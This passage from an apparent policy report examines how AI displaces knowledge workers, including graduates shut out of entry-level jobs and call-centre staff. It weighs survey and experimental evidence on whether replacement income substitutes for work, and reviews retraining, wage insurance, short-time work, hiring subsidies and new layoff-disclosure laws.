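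In Pennsylvania, women lost fewer dollars than men but a larger share of their pay, 32% compared with 26%. Studies differ on whether better-educated workers lose more. Manning and Aguirre cite one in which graduates lost 20% of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3%, and another in which better-educated workers lost less. Less educated workers have been more likely to lose a job in the first place. Researchers at the Chicago Fed found that Americans without a bachelor's degree were 67% more likely than those with one to lose a job in any given year. AI could reduce that difference, because much of what it does is graduate work.

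Manning and Aguirre's scores are forecasts based on earlier layoffs. Nobody has yet followed a large group of professionals for years after AI displaced them, and the forecast could be wrong for the analysts. Their skills resemble those of accountants, market researchers and consultants, which raises their score, but AI can do much of that work too. If all these occupations shrink together, they will be competing with one another for the remaining jobs. Manning and his colleagues accept that the scores are most useful when a layoff is fairly isolated. After a recession, employers usually start hiring for the same roles again, but as *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) points out, a role that AI takes over may never come back.

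Another reason for caution is that, in the official figures, managers and professionals found new jobs no more often than factory workers did. Some managers and professionals may have been using their savings to wait for a better offer, in which case their advantage would show up later, in their pay.

An occupation's score can also be badly wrong for a particular person. Manning and his colleagues compare two computer network architects who get the same high score: a 30-year-old in San Francisco who has worked in several industries, and a 56-year-old who has spent his whole career at one small company in a smaller city.

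### People who never get started

All these estimates compare what people earn now with what they earned before. A graduate who never gets a first job in her field has no earlier pay, so she does not appear in any of them. Goldman's finding that young workers adapt well applies only to young people who already had jobs.

The closest evidence comes from people who graduate in a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and closed within ten. For someone who would otherwise earn a constant $60,000 a year, the total loss would be about $30,000. Graduates caught up by moving to better employers once those employers were hiring again, though some less advantaged graduates never fully caught up.

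The 19% shortfall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found may persist even when the economy improves, if software does junior work more cheaply. Some graduates whom AI shuts out will find good careers elsewhere and lose nothing. Others will take jobs that don't need their degree, and their losses could last much longer than ten years. Nobody can measure yet how long these losses will last, because the first of these graduates left university only three or four years ago.

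Graduates also lose the years in which people learn the job. A junior analyst checks other people's figures and writes first drafts that a senior colleague heavily corrects, and after a few years she can tell when a number looks wrong. If AI complements this kind of practical knowledge, graduates are missing the experience most likely to protect them later.

AI gives firms an incentive to hire fewer juniors. Suppose a junior costs $60,000 a year and does work worth $50,000, so training her costs the firm $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, hiring her costs $55,000 a year more than using the software. Over three years, the cost of training her rises from $30,000 to $165,000. She may then leave for a competitor that paid nothing towards her training, so each firm would rather hire experienced staff whom another firm has trained.

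AI may also make training faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2023) that an assistant that suggests replies to call-centre agents raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14% on average and by about a third among novices. If an AI system can pass on the habits of the best staff, a beginner might learn in one year what used to take three. But beginners have to be hired first, and they do not necessarily learn to judge suggestions by following them.

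Stopping training new workers too early can also do harm. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that medicine would eventually not need people to read scans. The number of radiologists in the United States has since grown by 10% and there is still a large shortage, according to Fortune (2026). If hospitals had stopped training them, the shortage would now be much worse. AI is far more capable today, so stopping training is less certain to be a mistake, but a country that trains too few translators for a decade can't quickly make up the shortfall.

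### Call centres outside rich countries

Call centres have been one of the most reliable ways into office work in middle-income countries. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment in the world's call centres was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow about as fast as other office jobs, but since the release of ChatGPT they have stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

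That growth has not helped call-centre workers much. Of those in middle-income countries who move to another job, 10.8% go into technical support, customer success (looking after a firm's existing clients), or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures include people who left by choice, which is common in call centres, so they don't measure scarring, but they suggest that the Goldman pattern, in which young workers move up into analytical work, is less common in these countries.

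The Philippines seems to be an exception. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, though entry-level jobs are the weak point. Fortune also reported in May 2026 that offshore call-centre employment was rising. Philippine employment can grow during a global decline if companies are still moving work there from more expensive countries. In that case, some of the Philippine gains are other countries' losses, and they may end when little work is left to move.

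### Where the gains go

Much less is known about who gains. Suppose a firm replaces an analyst paid $90,000 a year with $15,000 of software and $10,000 of a senior colleague's time, saving $65,000 a year. If its competitors do the same, they will probably all have to cut prices, and customers will get most of the saving. If the firm has little competition, its shareholders keep it. If only one company sold software good enough for the job, it could charge almost $80,000 and take nearly all of the saving. At present several companies sell similar models, which limits what any of them can charge. The senior colleague may get a raise if she is hard to replace.

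Hers is the one case with some evidence, which suggests that she keeps her job but gets little extra pay. Neither the American payroll records nor the Danish research on chatbots shows much effect on earnings. Some staff may have gained in other ways, such as shorter days or less tedious work.

Most of the figures for employers' savings are targets. TP, one of the largest call-centre operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost-cutting, according to Revelio Labs. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Neither figure shows how much of the saving the operators will keep. The banks, airlines and phone companies that hire them will want lower prices, and they can threaten to buy the software directly.

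Customers probably gain most where competition is strong, as they have from cheap machine translation. The displaced analyst is a customer too, but prices would have to fall by 28% across everything she buys to make up for a drop in pay from $90,000 to $65,000. We have only models for the longer run, such as Restrepo's, in which nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computing power.

In the example, the firm saves $65,000 a year and the analyst earns $25,000 a year less in her new job, so the change passes the compensation test. The US government could tax the winners anywhere in the country to compensate her. The Philippine government would find this much harder. If software replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the saving may go to an operator based in Paris and an airline based in Chicago, and her government can tax little of it.

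## Whether replacement income makes up for a lost job

Suppose a government taxed the winners and paid the displaced analyst her old $90,000 a year until she would have retired. If her job gave her only money, she should be at least as well off as before, since she also has her days free. If she is clearly worse off, she has lost something the payment did not replace.

Nobody has tested with a large group of professionals whether replacement income makes up for a lost job. The evidence comes from surveys that asked people what payment they would accept, and from people who stopped working for other reasons or kept working when they didn't need to.

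### What workers say they would accept

For *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and the AI company Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind supported the survey. Jacobs starts from a simple model of the payment that would persuade someone to leave a job. In money terms:

payment needed = current pay + (what else the job gives her − what else she would have without it)

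If the analyst values her colleagues and sense of purpose at $15,000 a year, and expects to get $5,000 worth of the same things without the job, she needs $100,000 a year to leave. If she expects to get $30,000 worth from family and voluntary work, she will leave for $75,000.

Jacobs asked workers how important eight features of a job were to them, and grouped them by the type of feature they rated highest on average. He then asked whether they would quit for a guaranteed income if they kept benefits such as health care and pensions. The offers started at 60% of their salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%.

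| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Offer that at least half would accept | Would refuse even 120% | Plans with a basic income and no job (people could choose several) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits ("transactional") | 26% | 80% of salary | 14% | 79% would rest, travel or pursue hobbies |
| Purpose, learning and contributing to society ("intrinsic") | 33% | 90% | 23% | 57% would volunteer or care for someone |
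| Belonging and meeting people ("community") | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% would volunteer or care for someone |
| Status and recognition ("status-driven") | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% would look for other paid work or start a business |

The shares are based on the 6,224 workers Jacobs could classify. He left out 882 others, most of whom rated all four kinds of feature equally.

Of all 7,106 workers, slightly more than half would leave their jobs for a replacement income of 80% of their salary, and about three-quarters would leave for 100%. Twenty percent would refuse even 120%.

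The group sizes make pay look less important than it is. Nearly a third of the classified workers rated more than one motive equally highest, and Jacobs put them in the group for the rarer motive, so someone who gave both pay and purpose top marks counted as intrinsic. The group sizes therefore don't show that three-quarters of workers care more about something else than about money.

White-collar workers were only slightly more likely to refuse every offer (21%) than manual and service workers (17%). Part of that gap may come from India, where Jacobs could reach people only online. His Indian sample was 84% white-collar, and 29% of it refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other countries. Intrinsic motives were also only slightly more common among professionals (38%) than among skilled trades workers (33%) or service and sales workers (31%). Gheaus and Herzog's goods of work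 matter to many people, but professionals don't seem to have a special claim to them.

Intrinsic workers also asked for surprisingly little extra, between about two and six percentage points of salary more than otherwise similar transactional workers, depending on how Jacobs counted the people who refused every offer. For the analyst that is roughly $1,700 to $5,200 a year, far less than the $25,000 a year she would lose by taking a job at $65,000. But an average is a poor guide to the 23% of intrinsic workers who named no price.

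As Jacobs stresses, these choices were hypothetical, and people who told a pollster they would refuse 120% of their pay might accept a real offer. Some may have refused because they didn't trust the guarantee, and others because they expected raises. Jacobs tested the second explanation and found little support for it. Workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for less on average than workers over 55.

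Many of the people who accepted planned to find other paid work, so they would have had a new wage as well as the guaranteed income. Their answers show how much income would persuade them to leave their present job, which may be much less than would make up for never working again. They were also choosing to leave, whereas a displaced analyst has no choice.

### Lottery winners

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, by Stephanie Chan and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, reviews research on people who receive enough money to stop working and on several groups of people without jobs. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working.

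This looks like the opposite of what Jacobs found, but lottery winners had a financial reason to stay in their jobs that his respondents didn't have. Winners could keep both the prize and their salary, whereas workers in Jacobs's survey had to turn down the guaranteed income to keep their jobs.

Many prizes were also too small to live on. The average in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would bring in about $12,000 a year at 3% interest. In one American study, however, the average prize was $7.2 million, and even the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. A few very large jackpots may have raised these averages, but some of the winners who kept working clearly did not need to.

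Lottery winners used the money to work less. Swedish winners often took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or reduced their hours. They could choose how much work to give up, and most gave up a little.

### Losing work and leaving it

The best studies of unemployment look at factory closures and mass layoffs, because workers who lose their jobs that way seldom did anything to cause it. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and harms mental health by more than the lost income explains, and that the harm grows the longer people are unemployed.

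The harm can also be physical. After plant closures in Denmark, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die that year than they would otherwise have been, and still 11% more likely twenty years later. If two workers in a thousand would normally die in a year, a 79% increase would raise that to three or four. Denmark's benefits are generous but do not replace a whole salary.

Unemployed people are often in about as good a mood day to day as people with jobs, probably because they spend less of the day on things they dislike. A laid-off analyst might enjoy most of her afternoons and still feel that her life was going badly. A survey of only her mood would miss most of the harm.

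Money reduces the harm of losing a job. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted distress better than the loss of status, routine or shared purpose. Losing a job raises the risk of suicide less in American states with more generous unemployment benefits. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European workers, who have stronger safety nets but may also think differently about work. None of these studies shows how much harm would remain if benefits replaced the whole wage.

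Retired people have no job either, and they usually have less money than before, yet most do well. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% hardly changed, 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and 5% became happier. But retirement seems to make memory and other mental abilities decline faster, which measures of satisfaction don't capture.

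Most of these people had chosen to retire. The 20% to 30% who felt forced to stop were worse off than the others, even after researchers adjusted for health and income. Chan and colleagues conclude that choice is a large part of why retirees do so much better than the unemployed.

This is plausible, but people who choose to retire are also those whom retirement is likely to suit. They may do well because they wanted free time, not because they made the decision themselves. A study of mothers has the same ambiguity. Mothers at home who wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than mothers who had to work and wanted to be at home. If getting the life one wants is what matters, a displaced analyst who discovers that she likes her free time may do well, even though she did not choose to leave her job.

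People who go straight from unemployment into retirement provide a better test of what matters besides income. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose noticeably, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A larger European study found that depression fell by 23% when jobless people passed their country's early retirement age. They had not received more money or started doing anything new, and the only change was that they were no longer expected to have a job.

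A generous payment would not give a 45-year-old translator an excuse for being out of work. British research found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner is also out of work, or when many people of the same sex in the region are, so she might feel better if many others were in her position. But in Denmark, losing a job raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high, perhaps because it was harder to find another job.

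### Cash compared with a job

The closest test of money against work took place in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. The first group got a part-time job for eight weeks, walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. The second got the same amount of money for answering a weekly survey, and the third got only a small fee for the survey.

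The job raised well-being by 0.21 on an index that combined depression, stress, self-worth, life satisfaction and several similar measures. The cash raised it by 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The job reduced depression by almost as much as the difference in depression between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. After the eight weeks, about two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

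Most people would not call the work meaningful, and Hussam and colleagues found little sign that its social side or its purpose explained the benefit. They did find that the job made people feel more valuable to their families. Of the goods that philosophers list, this is closest to recognition.

The refugees had very little else to do. Bangladesh does not allow them to take formal jobs, only 11% had worked in the previous month, and they spent about eight hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result to other places and kinds of work. A former analyst with savings, friends and a city to live in would probably get more out of free time and money. The experiment is good evidence that a job can provide benefits that the same amount of cash can't, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be for someone like the analyst.

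A job guarantee in Austria gives similar evidence from a rich country. It ran from 2020 to 2024 in the municipality that includes Marienthal, a former factory town. In 1933, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues had described what happened to people there when the factory closed. The guarantee offered anyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months a job at or above the minimum wage agreed by unions and employers. Joining was voluntary, and nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down.

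Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the 62 people in the first cohort of a job programme by similar background and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. Those who had started had more structure in their days, more social contact, and a stronger sense of purpose and recognition than those still waiting. Their physical health hardly changed. Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns and found that the benefits mostly lasted into later years.

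The incomes of participants in the Austrian programme also rose, so the effect of the work can't be separated from the effect of the pay. The participants had been out of work for a long time, unlike a recently dismissed analyst, who may expect to find something better than a subsidised job. Part of the benefit also seems to have come before the work began, since people still waiting to start felt better and more included than similar unemployed people in other towns.

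Chan and colleagues left out basic-income trials because most participants either have jobs or still need them. The trials also pay far less than a professional's salary. Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018 is the most relevant, because its 2,000 participants were unemployed and had not chosen to be. They received €560 a month, roughly what the basic unemployment benefit paid, and kept it if they found work. In a survey at the end, they rated their lives at 7.3 out of ten, compared with 6.8 among other unemployed people, but fewer than a third of them answered.

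In a more recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Most already had jobs, and those who worked less did so by choice. Recipients' mental health improved in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second. These trials suggest that unconditional payments can help somewhat, at least for a time, but they don't show whether a full salary would make up for a lost career.

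### Keeping the job but losing the best part of it

Replacement income doesn't help people who keep their jobs and their pay but lose the tasks they enjoyed. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, looked for the tasks where this is most likely. They asked 202 American workers to rate how meaningful 171 tasks were, all from occupations the workers knew well. They then had a language model imitate the workers in rating 10,131 tasks, and compared computer-based tasks that had high exposure to AI with those that had low exposure.

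Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work, and the less exposed tasks with relationships, meeting people in person and noticing how others feel. This suggests that AI is more likely to take over a translator's first draft, where she decides how a sentence should sound, than her conversation with a client about what the text is for.

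The result is less certain for creativity than for happiness and freedom. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the ratings that people gave, the difference in creativity disappeared, but the others remained. They also counted any difference of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so some of the differences are small. Their measure of exposure comes from patents, not from how people use AI at work.

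Ranjit and colleagues argue that the central risk is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they did not follow anyone whose tasks changed. A worker who can choose what to hand over, as Siân can but Sarah Michele can't, may give the software the dull tasks and keep the enjoyable ones.

People can also lose recognition while keeping their jobs. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024 about how they expected AI to change their jobs. Those in IT and health care expected better working hours but lower social standing, because other people would assume that the software did most of the work. Waiters, bartenders and other service workers expected no better hours but more prestige from working with AI. The sample was small, and few of the service or health workers had used AI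 much in their jobs.

### Offering the money or imposing it

The evidence counts equally against giving displaced workers only cash and against the idea that most people need the particular job they have. Most workers say they would leave their jobs if they kept their full pay, most retirees are content, and even a few hours a week of counting neighbours did the refugees a lot of good. In studies of older people, an hour or two of volunteering a week was enough to improve well-being. Most people probably need something to do that others value, and far fewer need to remain translators or analysts.

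Employers can't easily tell who those people are, but they could let them identify themselves. In the earlier example, a bureau has twenty translators and work for ten. If people behave as they told Jacobs they would, an offer of 80% of salary until retirement would attract about ten volunteers, and the translators who cared most about the work would tend to stay. If managers instead chose ten people at random and gave them the same money, about two of the ten would have refused even 120%.

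Such an offer would be expensive for the bureau, which would keep paying eight of the ten salaries to people who no longer worked there and would also have to pay for the software. Few firms would make such an offer unless the state paid for part of it. Offers below 60% might attract some volunteers for less money, but Jacobs did not ask about them.

The offer would also do nothing for the graduates the bureau would have hired. They have no salary to take 80% of, so Jacobs couldn't ask them his question. At the Translation Bureau in Ottawa, the loss falls mainly on these graduates. This is worrying because Chan and colleagues report that the psychological damage from unemployment may last longest in people who experience it when they are young.

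## Which labour-market measures have worked

Most governments try to get displaced workers into another job, and economists have evaluated enough of these schemes to know roughly which ones raise earnings. The evidence comes mainly from factory workers and people on low pay, so it may not apply to translators and analysts.

### Retraining

Many recent bills in Congress on AI and jobs centre on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). General retraining, in which displaced people choose a course and the government pays for it, has a mediocre record. In a large randomised trial of America's main workforce programme in the early 2010s, one-to-one help from an adviser raised people's earnings, but adding money for training made no clear difference within two and a half years. That may have been too soon to judge, because people earn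 little while they study.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan matched the earnings of displaced workers in Washington State with their community-college records and found that a year of courses raised long-run pay by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Most of the gain came from technical, maths and science courses, and other courses raised pay little or not at all. A 13% raise on the analyst's new salary of $65,000 would be $8,450 a year, about a third of the $25,000 gap. But she may gain less, because she already has a degree and a year of programming courses is a worse investment now than it was in the 1990s.

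Sector-specific training works better. Organisers start with employers who are short of staff, select applicants who seem likely to finish, train them for a certificate those employers recognise and help them find a job. Lawrence Katz and three co-authors reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in 2022 and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%, largely because people moved into better-paid industries. The analyst would probably gain less, since she already worked in a well-paid industry and these programmes mostly take people on low incomes whom good employers overlook. Some of the most successful programmes also trained people for IT support and financial office work, much of which AI can now do.

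### Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962 to 2022 the United States ran a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Workers petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoff. If so, the government paid for their training and extended their unemployment benefits for up to three years, as long as they kept training.

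Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed about 300,000 workers whose petitions for retraining help were assigned to investigators more or less at random. Some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so similar workers from the same industry could get help or miss out by luck. Those who took the help lost roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more than the others. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, people who got help were also much more likely to move or change industry, which may matter for clerks in small state capitals.

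By the tenth year, however, the two groups were earning the same. Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date, since most of the courses led to short vocational qualifications. Skills could go out of date even faster if AI keeps learning them.

Whether the programme was worth the money depends partly on whether the extended benefits count as a cost. Two years of training at about $10,000 a year and benefits at $15,000 a year came to about $50,000, roughly what the workers gained. Hyman puts the annual return at between 0% and 9.1%. The $30,000 in benefits went to the workers themselves, so it was a cost to taxpayers but not to the country as a whole. Anyone who thinks the workers were owed the benefits anyway would count only the $20,000 for training as the cost of the extra earnings.

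An earlier evaluation by Mathematica, a research firm, found that the programme had little effect. It compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and followed them for only four years. Many participants finished training after the 2008 crash, when jobs were scarce, while the comparison group had started looking for work earlier. Hyman's method also accounts better for hidden differences between the two groups, so his result is probably more accurate.

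### Wage insurance

Workers aged 50 or over in the same programme could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. The subsidy makes a lower-paid job more attractive, so people should accept one sooner.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people just above and just below 50, the age at which workers become eligible for the insurance. People aged 49 and 50 are otherwise much alike, so a jump in employment at 50 should come from the insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which pulls people out of work, so the economists subtracted the jump they found among workers whose petitions the government had rejected.

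Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and they found one about three months sooner. Excluding the subsidy, they earned over $18,000 more over four years than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. The effect on employment had disappeared by the end of that period. The extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefits together exceeded what the government paid out.

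Hyman and colleagues found little sign that wage insurance pushed people into bad jobs, as critics had feared, or moved them into growing industries, as supporters had hoped. The effects were similar at all levels of education, and some workers came from services, which is encouraging for office workers. But fewer than 0.3% of Americans making new unemployment claims were eligible. If every displaced analyst had wage insurance, some would get jobs sooner only by taking ones that other applicants would have got.

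The rules also matter. A Canadian experiment with a more generous subsidy had modest effects, partly because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that.

### What the analyst would get

The analyst who went from $90,000 to $65,000 would have received nothing from this scheme, because imports didn't cause her job loss and her new salary is $15,000 above the limit. The scheme also requires her to be at least 50 when she starts the new job, normally work at least 32 hours a week and not return to her old firm, according to *Quick overview for RTAA final rule* (2024), a summary by the state agency Virginia Works. The U.S. Department of Labor says the programme has not been able to certify new workers since 1 July 2022. Representative Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would revive it, but only for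 job losses due to trade.

If Congress dropped the conditions on age, cause and salary, she would receive half of her $25,000 annual gap for two years, or $25,000 in total. That would cover about 6% of her total loss of roughly $417,000. If the old $10,000 cap still applied, she would reach it in less than ten months, and it would cover 2.4%. Even if her pay recovered fully within ten years, the uncapped payments would cover only about 14% of her loss.

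Wage insurance would help her more by getting her back to work sooner. If she started the new job three months earlier, she would earn an extra $16,250, more than the capped subsidy. The government would gain about $10,700, assuming taxes took 30% of the extra pay and unemployment benefits would have cost $450 a week. That would pay for the capped subsidy but less than half of the uncapped one. So wage insurance can be good value for the government, as the study found, but only if it leaves nearly all of a professional's loss uncovered.

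### Short-time work

In Germany, a firm that is short of orders can cut its employees' hours instead of dismissing some of them. The state then pays 60% of the net pay they lose, or 67% if they have children. If the analyst's firm halved her hours, she would have about $72,000 instead of $90,000, ignoring tax.

Short-time work protected jobs in Germany during the 2009 recession. Output fell by more than 5%, over a million people were on the scheme, and unemployment hardly rose. Estimates of the jobs it saved range from about 200,000 to 500,000, fewer than the number of people on it, because firms would have kept many of them anyway. Short-time work is much less effective when the lost demand isn't coming back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italian firms with access to a similar scheme kept many more of their staff while the subsidy lasted, but that workers gained little in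 the long run.

The scheme could cover salaried translators, but demand for translators is unlikely to return to normal after a few bad months. Keeping twenty translators on half-time would take a permanent subsidy. Germany has a newer scheme, introduced in April 2024, that may suit them better. If structural change affects at least a fifth of a firm's staff, or a tenth in smaller firms, the state pays affected workers the same 60% or 67% of lost net pay while they train for other work with the same employer. The employer pays for the courses and needs an agreement with the workers' representatives. The scheme depends on the firm having other work to offer, and it is too early to know how well it works.

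### Public jobs

Public job creation has the worst reputation of the standard measures. In 2018 David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found that participants were hardly more likely to find ordinary jobs afterwards, and sometimes less likely. Training and subsidies to employers did better, particularly after two or three years.

It is fair to judge a public job scheme by whether participants move into private jobs if that is its purpose. The job guarantee in Marienthal was meant to give people work, and it did. Kasy and Lehner found that long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply, and total unemployment fell nearly as much, so the scheme doesn't seem to have put other people out of work. Whether it succeeded depends on whether one sees a job as a way of earning money or as something worth having in itself.

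Few such schemes have been for professionals. One was the Federal Writers' Project, which the US government set up in 1935 alongside larger projects for musicians and theatre workers. It employed more than 6,000 people at its peak, many of them teachers, librarians and clerks who had never been writers. They wrote guidebooks to every state and recorded the memories of more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved. Nobody tracked the writers afterwards to see whether the project helped their careers.

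Under Sperling's plan, most knowledge workers would have to change profession. An easier option for governments that employ professionals is to keep hiring beginners. The Translation Bureau could keep some of its 339 posts for new graduates, though it would have to find the money or save less.

### Earnings or a profession

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and suggested that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on earnings and employment. If so, the choice between them depends on their other effects. Wage insurance gets the analyst back to work quickly, in whatever job she can find, while training delays her return but may let her do skilled work that she likes. If her main loss is income, wage insurance is the better choice because it's cheaper. But if Gheaus and Herzog are right that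 work provides goods money can't buy, there is a reason to pay for her training even if she earns no more in the end.

Wage insurance also pays more to people who lose more pay. A cashier whose pay falls from $30,000 to $24,000 would get $3,000 a year and the analyst would get $12,500, although the cashier probably needs the money more. A government could defend this as insurance, since people with more to lose usually want more cover. A government that wanted to help the least advantaged would keep a low cap or spend the money on unemployment benefits.

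### Schemes that wait for a layoff

Most of these measures start when an employer lays off workers or cuts their hours. But AI has reduced young people's employment mainly by reducing hiring, and freelancers are losing commissions to it, so the measures miss many of the people it has hurt most.

| Measure | What starts it | A freelancer who loses commissions | A graduate who is never hired |
|---|---|---|---|
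| Trade Adjustment Assistance and its wage insurance | A layoff that the government blames on trade | No | No |
| German short-time work | An employer cuts employees' hours | No | No |
| Ordinary American unemployment insurance | Losing a job after earning enough in it | Usually not | No |
| Austrian job guarantee | Nine months of unemployment | Yes, if she has no work at all | Yes |

The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending adjustment assistance to workers who lose their jobs to technology. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, so investigators would have less to prove about each layoff. Investigators already found it hard to tell the effects of trade from those of automation. But Sarah Michele could not apply even if translators were on the list, because nobody laid her off.

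Unemployment insurance can cover freelancers. During the pandemic the United States paid benefits to them and to people whose work record was too short to qualify normally. The programme reached millions of people quickly, but it was easy to cheat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid in the pandemic were fraudulent. A permanent scheme could check claims against tax records, though a freelancer whose income has dropped by half is harder to assess than one with no income.

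Denmark has the clearest example of an unemployment benefit for people who were never hired. New graduates can claim it for up to a year, at a reduced rate, if they join an insurance fund soon after finishing their course. It gives them time to look for work but doesn't create any jobs.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill that would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of worker. It would allow benefits to last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Unemployment was 4.2% in September, and at that rate displaced analysts would not get the extra weeks, even if nobody was hiring analysts.

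Hiring subsidies help people who don't yet have a job. Between 2007 and 2009 Sweden roughly halved the payroll tax that employers paid on young workers, to about 15% of their wages. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that this raised the employment rate of young people by two to three percentage points. Another study of the same tax cut found a smaller effect, and estimated that each extra job cost more than four times as much as hiring someone directly at the average wage. Most of the money went to employers for young people they would have hired anyway.

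A similar tax cut in the United States would probably do little for junior analysts. In the earlier example, a firm loses $55,000 a year by hiring a junior on $60,000 instead of using software. A tax cut worth 16% of her pay would save the firm $9,600, which would persuade only firms already close to hiring her. To bring back many junior jobs, a government would have to pay most of the salary, which it could afford only for a limited number of training posts. Translation posts might qualify, because the public needs people who can tell when a translation is wrong.

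Firms also tend to use training money for the staff they already have. Britain charges large employers 0.5% of their pay bill and lets them spend it on apprenticeships, which now include training as a solicitor or accountant. Many firms spent it on management courses for experienced staff. In January 2026 the government stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21. That should leave more money for beginners, but it also excludes most university graduates from the funding.

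### Notice and disclosure

In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about automation on the form that employers file before a large layoff. The employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff and then names the technology. In a little over a year more than 160 companies filed the form, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site, and none ticked the box.

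Employers tell the public something quite different. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it counted. Neither this count nor the one from government forms reliably measures displacement, because investors may be pleased to hear that a company is replacing staff with AI, while reporting it on a government form gains the company nothing and might cause trouble.

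California's new law is stricter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. If AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer's notice must list the functions it will automate. The law does not change the 60-day notice period, the fines or which employers must give notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). A mass layoff in California generally means at least 50 people, so a firm like Dukaan could replace 23 workers without notice.

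Legislators removed two requirements from SB 951 before it became law, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Employers would have had to notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI, and larger employers would have had to let displaced workers bid first for other jobs in the firm. The final law orders the state to report by 2028 on AI's effects on hiring. Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices since October 2026.

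Two other proposals would count the missing jobs. One is New York's AI Labor Information Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026. It would make companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, report each year how many people AI had displaced. *Senate Bill S8706B* (New York State Senate, 2026) would also require them to report the number of "positions previously filled" that they had decided not to fill because of AI. That count would include posts like the 339 in Ottawa if a private company cut them, but not jobs that a new company never created. In August the sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, and she has until the end of 2026 to decide, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

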